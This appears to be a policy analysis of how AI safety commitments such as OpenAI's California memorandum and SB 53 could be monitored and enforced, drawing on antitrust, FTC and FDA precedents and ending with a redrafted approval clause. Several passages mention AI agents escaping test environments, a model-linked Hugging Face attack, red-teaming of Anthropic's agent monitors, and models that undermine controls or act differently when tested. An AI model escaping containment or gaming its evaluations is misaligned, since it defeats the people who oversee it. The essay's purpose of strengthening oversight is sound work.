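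In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would pre-empt state laws on AI development for three years (GovTech, *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years*, 2026). A safety group said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

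That same week, OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) proposed a national framework based on the states' frontier safety laws. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* described this as "reverse federalism", because Congress would adopt rules that the states had tried first. The framework would give developers a single set of rules, but it could spread SB 53's weaknesses nationwide.

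Congress had not passed a pre-emption law by early December. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith et al., 2026) argues that Democratic control of both chambers from January 2027 makes a federal standard possible, but that state laws will probably still vary.

If Congress pre-empted state AI laws, OpenAI's memorandum with California would be more likely to survive than SB 53. SB 53 is a state law about AI development, while the memorandum is an agreement that OpenAI signed, and it rests on charity law that also applies to universities and food banks. Congress often leaves such general laws in place when it pre-empts state rules for a particular industry.

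A dispute over frequent-flyer miles shows how a court might treat the memorandum. Federal law bars states from enforcing laws related to airlines' prices, routes and services. In *American Airlines v. Wolens* (1995), customers sued the airline for changing its loyalty programme after they had earned their miles. The US Supreme Court rejected their claims under Illinois's consumer fraud law but let their contract claims proceed, because those rested on promises the airline itself had made. If a court applied the same reasoning to AI, a federal law might block California's unfair competition claims against OpenAI but still let the state enforce the memorandum.

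The comparison is imperfect because the airline's customers were private parties, whereas California obtained OpenAI's promises by using its official powers. A judge might decide that the state was regulating AI through a contract, especially if Congress wrote a broad pre-emption clause. The promise to reduce risks to "teens and others" looks much more like an AI rule than the nonprofit's right to appoint directors, which is ordinary corporate governance, so it would be more exposed to pre-emption. The SSC could probably keep its power to halt releases, because a contract between the nonprofit and the company also grants that power. If a court did suspend California's right to enforce the memorandum, the state could later regain it, because the pre-emption in the June draft would end after three years and the memorandum has no expiry date.

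## How monitors, expiry dates and enforcement capacity decided the outcomes

A safety promise, whether in a memorandum or a statute, restrains a developer only if somebody notices a breach and can act on it in time. In the table, "time taken" normally runs from when the terms took effect to the first lawsuit, settlement or official finding over a breach.

| Case | Instrument | Who watched | Term | Penalty | Breach found? | Time taken | What followed |
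|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's promise to pause (2023) | Company policy | Anthropic | Until changed | None | No | 2 years 5 months to the rewrite | Anthropic dropped the firm promise |
| OpenAI's restructuring (2025) | Signed memorandum; Delaware's statement | SSC; meetings with the states | No expiry | None set | No | 13 months so far | California sued under general law |
| OpenAI under SB 53 (2026) | Statute | Attorney general, staff, watchdogs | No expiry | Up to $1 million per violation | Not publicly | 11 months so far | OpenAI named a looser framework |
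| Mission Health (2019) | Purchase agreement | Monitor paid by a foundation | Mostly 10 years | None; order to perform | Alleged | Almost 5 years | Trial pending |
| Google Buzz (2011) | FTC order | Outside assessor | 20 years | Per violation | Alleged, then settled | 10 months | $22.5 million |
| Facebook (2012) | FTC order | Outside assessor | 20 years | Per violation | Alleged, then settled | 7 years | $5 billion and a new order |
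| Twitter (2011) | FTC order | Outside assessor | 20 years | Per violation | Alleged, then settled | 11 years | $150 million and a new order |
| Live Nation (2010) | Consent decree | DOJ; monitor from 2020 | 10 years, then extended | Contempt; also $1 million per violation from 2020 | Alleged, then settled | About 9½ years | Tougher decree, then a new lawsuit |
| Microsoft (2002) | Consent decree | Technical committee | 5 years, extended to 8½ | Contempt | Late documentation; no wilful breach found | Almost 4 years to an agreed rewrite | Two extensions |
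| Google search (2025) | Judgment after trial | Technical committee | 6 years | Contempt | No | 10 months so far | Both sides appealed |
| Nvidia and Mellanox (2020) | Chinese merger conditions | SAMR | Until SAMR lifts them | 1–10% of annual revenue | Preliminary finding | 5 years 5 months | No final decision |
| T-Mobile and Sprint (2018) | National security agreement | CFIUS | Not published | Civil penalty | Yes | About 6 years | $60 million |

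Regulators accused the company of breaking its terms in seven of these cases, and took a median of about six years to do so. A developer that releases five major models a year would release 30 in that time. Only the T-Mobile case ended in a final finding of breach.

Many of these cases are well known because something went wrong. Companies that meet their conditions rarely make the news, so the table cannot show how often conditions fail.

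### Monitors

Most of the paid monitors failed to find breaches early. Facebook and Twitter went through several rounds of assessment while the conduct that later cost them money continued. The first monitor at Mission Hospital found HCA compliant every year while patients and staff complained.

Microsoft's committee did better because it tested the company's manuals by building software from them, while PwC could rely largely on what Facebook's managers said. Both companies paid for their own monitoring, so that alone does not explain the difference.

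Facebook and Mission each got a new monitor with broader duties, which allows a rough comparison over time. Both new monitors soon reported problems. Any monitor would have looked harder after the public scandals that preceded their arrival, but having to gather their own evidence probably also helped. A tougher mandate does not always lead to reports of problems, since X's current assessor has found no material non-compliance.

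In March 2026, one staff member from the research group METR spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that the exercise exposed several previously unknown vulnerabilities. Like Microsoft's committee, METR tested the system itself instead of reviewing documents about it.

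Having a monitor explains much less about whether a company fixes the problems the monitor finds. HCA still disputes the findings on emergency and cancer care, and the FTC has not adopted the changes it proposed after Meta's assessor reported gaps. A monitor would have made little difference in Nvidia's case, because everyone could see that US export controls had changed what the company sold in China.

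### Expiry dates

The expiry date mattered to Live Nation, which accepted a tougher decree when the old one had seven months left. Microsoft's original five-year term would have expired before the company produced usable documentation, so the government needed extensions. HCA kept long-term acute care at Mission's Asheville site for the promised two years, and the unit later closed.

The length of the term explains little about the other outcomes. Facebook's first order still had about 13 years to run when the company paid $5 billion. The California hospitals that became Verity had conditions lasting up to ten years, but their operator went bankrupt in the third year. The FTC released Rytr from its order after about a year. A long term is useful only if the company survives and the regulator still wants to enforce the conditions.

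Terms with no expiry date, like SAMR's and California's, never force the regulator to decide whether they still work. A regular review would force that decision, and the company would stay bound by the terms even if the regulator was slow.

### Enforcement capacity

Regulators have much less money and fewer staff than the companies they supervise. In fiscal 2024, the FTC had a budget of about $425 million and roughly 1,300 staff for all its work, and it asked Congress for $383.6 million and 1,100 staff for 2026. In 2019, the year of Facebook's penalty, it told Congress that about 40 employees worked full time on privacy and data security. Meta says it has spent $8 billion on its privacy programme since 2019, which is almost 19 times the FTC's 2024 budget.

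California's Department of Justice has a budget of more than $1 billion a year and more than 5,000 staff, but it also runs crime laboratories and represents state agencies in court, and its charity registry covers more than 100,000 organisations. Delaware's Department of Justice has only a few hundred staff, who also prosecute most of the state's crimes because Delaware has no district attorneys. The department needed outside help to review OpenAI's restructuring.

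More staff would not have solved every problem. The DOJ had plenty of antitrust lawyers but took more than nine years to act against Live Nation, partly because venues were afraid to complain. North Carolina had the resources to sue HCA, but its case has been slow because the contract did not define "discontinue".

The powers a regulator keeps after approval seem to matter more. When its Medicare and Medicaid payments were at risk, Mission corrected the problems federal inspectors had found, while the attorney general's case over the purchase agreement has gone nearly three years without a trial.

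It also helps to have more than one enforcer. When the DOJ settled with Live Nation midway through the 2026 trial, 33 states and the District of Columbia continued the case and won. Delaware could act against OpenAI if a future California attorney general lost interest. Not For Private Gain argues that OpenAI's decisions before and after its agents first escaped are exactly the kind covered by the commitments both states secured.

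### The FTC's study of merger remedies

A dozen cases are too few to show which conditions work in general. In 2017 the FTC published a larger study, covering 89 of its merger orders from 2006 to 2012. For 50 of them, staff interviewed companies in the affected markets and collected sales data. They counted an order as a success if competition stayed at its earlier level or returned to it within two or three years. More than 80% of the 50 orders succeeded. Every sale of an ongoing business succeeded, compared with about 70% of sales of selected assets.

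PYMNTS's *Methodology Matters* (2024) called the study the most comprehensive evaluation of remedies so far, but said weaknesses in its method undercut its conclusions. In *Revisiting Structural Remedies*, the economist John Kwoka criticized some widely cited studies for using inconsistent standards of "success". The result depends heavily on that standard, because a market can seem competitive to the companies in it while customers pay more than before.

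Kwoka (2018) instead examined price changes, using about 50 studies of completed mergers with about 120 observations for individual products. An effective remedy should leave prices no higher than they would have been without the merger. Prices rose by an average of 7.1% where the agencies had required a company to sell assets, and by 16.0% where they had relied on behavioural conditions.

The agencies may have used behavioural conditions in mergers that were harder to fix, which would weaken what looks like strong evidence against them. Two FTC economists, Vita and Osinski, also found "serious flaws in the size, construction, and composition" of Kwoka's sample, according to *Kwoka’s Mergers, Merger Control, and Remedies* (2018), a reply in the same dispute.

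Even if the FTC's more favourable figures are right, they mostly concern asset sales, so they are weak evidence that a long-term duty to behave well would work. AI safety has no close equivalent to selling a business, because a dangerous model remains dangerous under a new owner.

### Required and promised drug studies

Drug approvals allow a more direct comparison between legal duties and promises. When the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves a drug, the law may require the company to carry out follow-up studies. The company can also agree in writing to do studies that no law requires. Both kinds can attach to the same approval, and the company must report on both every year. FDA's *Report on the Performance of Drugs and Biologics Firms* gives their status at the end of September 2024:

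| | Required studies | Promised studies |
|---|---|---|
| Open studies | 1,636 | 386 |
| Open studies off schedule | 30% | 20% |
| Off schedule, leaving out required paediatric studies | 23% | 20% |
| Set up in fiscal 2018 and since fulfilled | 35% of 316 | 69% of 100 |
| Set up in fiscal 2018 and now delayed | 24% | 10% |

The share of open studies that are off schedule is ten percentage points higher among those companies are legally required to do than among those they only promised to do. But the required studies are probably harder on average. Many test drugs in children, which often has to wait for safety results in adults, and 41% of these pediatric studies are off schedule. Without them, the gap shrinks to three points. The FDA also generally measures delay against the original schedule, even if it later accepted that a company needed more time.

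The figures therefore show that a legal duty doesn't guarantee compliance, but not that it makes companies slower. A drug company also has a stronger reason to complete a promised study than AI developers have to keep most voluntary commitments, because it made the promise in writing to an agency whose approval it will need for its next drug. An AI developer that rewrites its safety framework usually won't need such an approval.

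Only 17% of the 113 required studies to confirm whether drugs approved early work are off schedule, the lowest share of any large group of required studies. Companies must report on them about every six months, and the FDA can withdraw a drug if the company fails to carry out its study. This fits the evidence from Mission, where the threat of losing federal payments worked better than a lawsuit, though these studies may also differ from the others in other ways.

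Relying on companies' own reports has limits even under these rules. In fiscal 2024, the FDA did not receive 101 of the 750 annual reports due that year.

### When a breach pays

A company that cares only about money will break a term when the gain is greater than the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty:

*gain > chance of detection × penalty*

OpenAI said in March 2026 that its revenue had reached $2 billion a month, or about $66 million a day. It may be higher now. If OpenAI could release a model two weeks early by skipping tests that its SB 53 framework promises, and the model added 5% to revenue, the company would gain about $46 million. The maximum SB 53 penalty is $1 million, which equals about 22 minutes of revenue. If the state had a one-in-four chance of detecting and proving the violation, the expected penalty would be at most $250,000.

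The penalty would have to be at least $184 million to make this breach unprofitable, or $92 million if only half of the extra revenue were profit. Under California's unfair competition law, at $2,500 per violation, a $184 million penalty would require about 73,600 violations. A judge could reach that number by counting every misled customer, but not by counting skipped tests. A penalty also deters less if it arrives six years later rather than the next month.

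Suppose a court orders OpenAI to withdraw the model. OpenAI gained 14 days of extra revenue and has a one-in-four chance of losing the extra revenue for as long as the order lasts. The breach is no longer profitable if the order would last more than 56 days, whether the model earns an extra $3 million a day or $30 million, so the state does not have to prove how much the breach was worth. Unlike a fine, the order also removes the danger, because the model stops running.

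The calculation leaves out damage to the company's reputation and lawsuits by victims, both of which would further deter a breach. It also assumes that the court acts. A judge may hesitate to withdraw a product that millions of people use, and a developer cannot get a model's weights back once it has published them. Holding a model back before release is much easier, so a condition should require the company to obtain approval first.

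### What OpenAI already lets outsiders examine

On 16 November 2026, the day California sued it, OpenAI announced a programme that gives outside groups access to its models and internal systems. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four groups, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The programme shows that some of the access a monitor would need is practical, though the groups' terms differ.

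| What a monitor would need | What the programme allows |
|---|---|
| Unreleased models | Transluce gets a handful of models, at least one of them internal-only |
| Training and test records | METR can sample data from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run |
| Conversations with staff | Apollo can speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved |
| Internal messages | None of the groups can read OpenAI's Slack |
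| More access on request | OpenAI decides, but Transluce can publish what it refused |
| Full findings for the regulator | Transluce's unredacted report goes to the SSC, not to California |
| Continuous presence | Transluce has six weeks and Apollo four months |

Apollo Research is sending a team of six to investigate whether OpenAI's models try to undermine the controls on them, according to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). METR can set its own priorities within the training run it is examining. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its staff can read models' raw reasoning and will take no payment from OpenAI. But Transluce cannot publish results about internal-only models, which are the hardest for outsiders to check.

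Goodfire's role is different because its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thought this arrangement looked much like contract work. The work may be useful to OpenAI, but a regulator could not treat it as independent monitoring.

Sam Altman promised in September that outside evaluators would have "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that an employee who could speak only to approved colleagues and had no Slack would not have much access. Assessors can, however, ask to speak to other employees. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such assessments and that it expects to make the assessments deeper, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). By 4 December, Apollo had said that OpenAI had narrowed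 Apollo's work in ways that might prevent a firm conclusion, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026).

Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessments, detailed public reports at least every quarter, and the same access as employees who do similar work. OpenAI's concerns about security and trade secrets are legitimate, but it could address them by vetting the monitor's staff and limiting what they take off the premises. Inspectors already work inside banks and nuclear plants, which also have secrets to protect.

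### Clause 11, rewritten

OpenAI can comply with clause 11 of its memorandum even if nobody asks the SSC for a decision. The following version would require a decision. It assumes that OpenAI Group PBC ("the company") signs the memorandum alongside the nonprofit, and that a schedule lists the tests.

1. Trigger. A covered model is one that equals or beats the company's best released model on any scheduled test. The company shall run those tests in an environment that the monitor has checked. It shall obtain the SSC's written approval before it tests a covered model's hacking ability with any usual safeguard switched off, lets the model act inside the company without a person approving each action, or releases it.
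2. Evidence. When it asks for approval, the company shall give the SSC and the monitor all scheduled test results, including abandoned runs, and proof that it tested the version it plans to use. It shall also describe how it will contain the model, and list the safeguards it rejected and why. The SSC shall record its votes and reasons.
3. Access. The attorney general shall appoint the monitor and the company shall pay. The monitor may see anything that a senior safety researcher at the company may see, including internal messages, and may speak to any employee alone. It shall repeat at least one in five scheduled tests and send an unredacted report to the SSC and the attorney general every three months. Either side may use the reports in court.
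4. Deadline. The SSC shall decide within 14 days of receiving complete evidence. If it does not decide, the company may not proceed. The company shall tell the attorney general within 72 hours of learning that a model has escaped a test environment.
5. Penalty. If the company proceeds without approval, it shall stop within 24 hours. It may resume only after eight weeks and with the SSC's approval. It shall pay the state any revenue it earned from the breach, and it consents to a court order enforcing this paragraph.
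6. Review. Every year the monitor shall propose changes to the schedule. If the attorney general and the SSC cannot agree on them within 60 days, the monitor's version applies. Existing tests stay in force until new ones replace them, and this clause does not expire.

The eight-week stop comes from the deterrence example, and a regulator that expected to catch fewer breaches would need a longer one. The payment is tied to the company's revenue because California courts can refuse to enforce a contractual payment that only punishes. A judge would probably find it easier to order the company to give up what it gained.

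The first trigger would have covered the hacking tests behind the Hugging Face attack if the models were as capable as OpenAI's best released model. The current clause mentions only release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests on a finished model could not have caught that incident. The SSC might still have approved the tests, but California would have a record of what the SSC knew and why it agreed.

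OpenAI could reasonably object that a fixed list of tests may be outdated within months. Developers may also train models to do well on the listed tests, and some models behave differently when they detect that they are being tested. An outdated list could do harm if the SSC treated a pass as proof of safety.

The annual review reduces this problem, but a developer might release five models between reviews. The clause could let the monitor add tests at any time, but the company would then be agreeing to rules it had not seen, and the more freedom the monitor had, the less willing a developer would be to sign. The rest of the clause does not depend on the tests staying current, so a judge could still check whether the SSC approved a hacking test before it began, whether the monitor saw the logs, and whether the company stopped when it had to.
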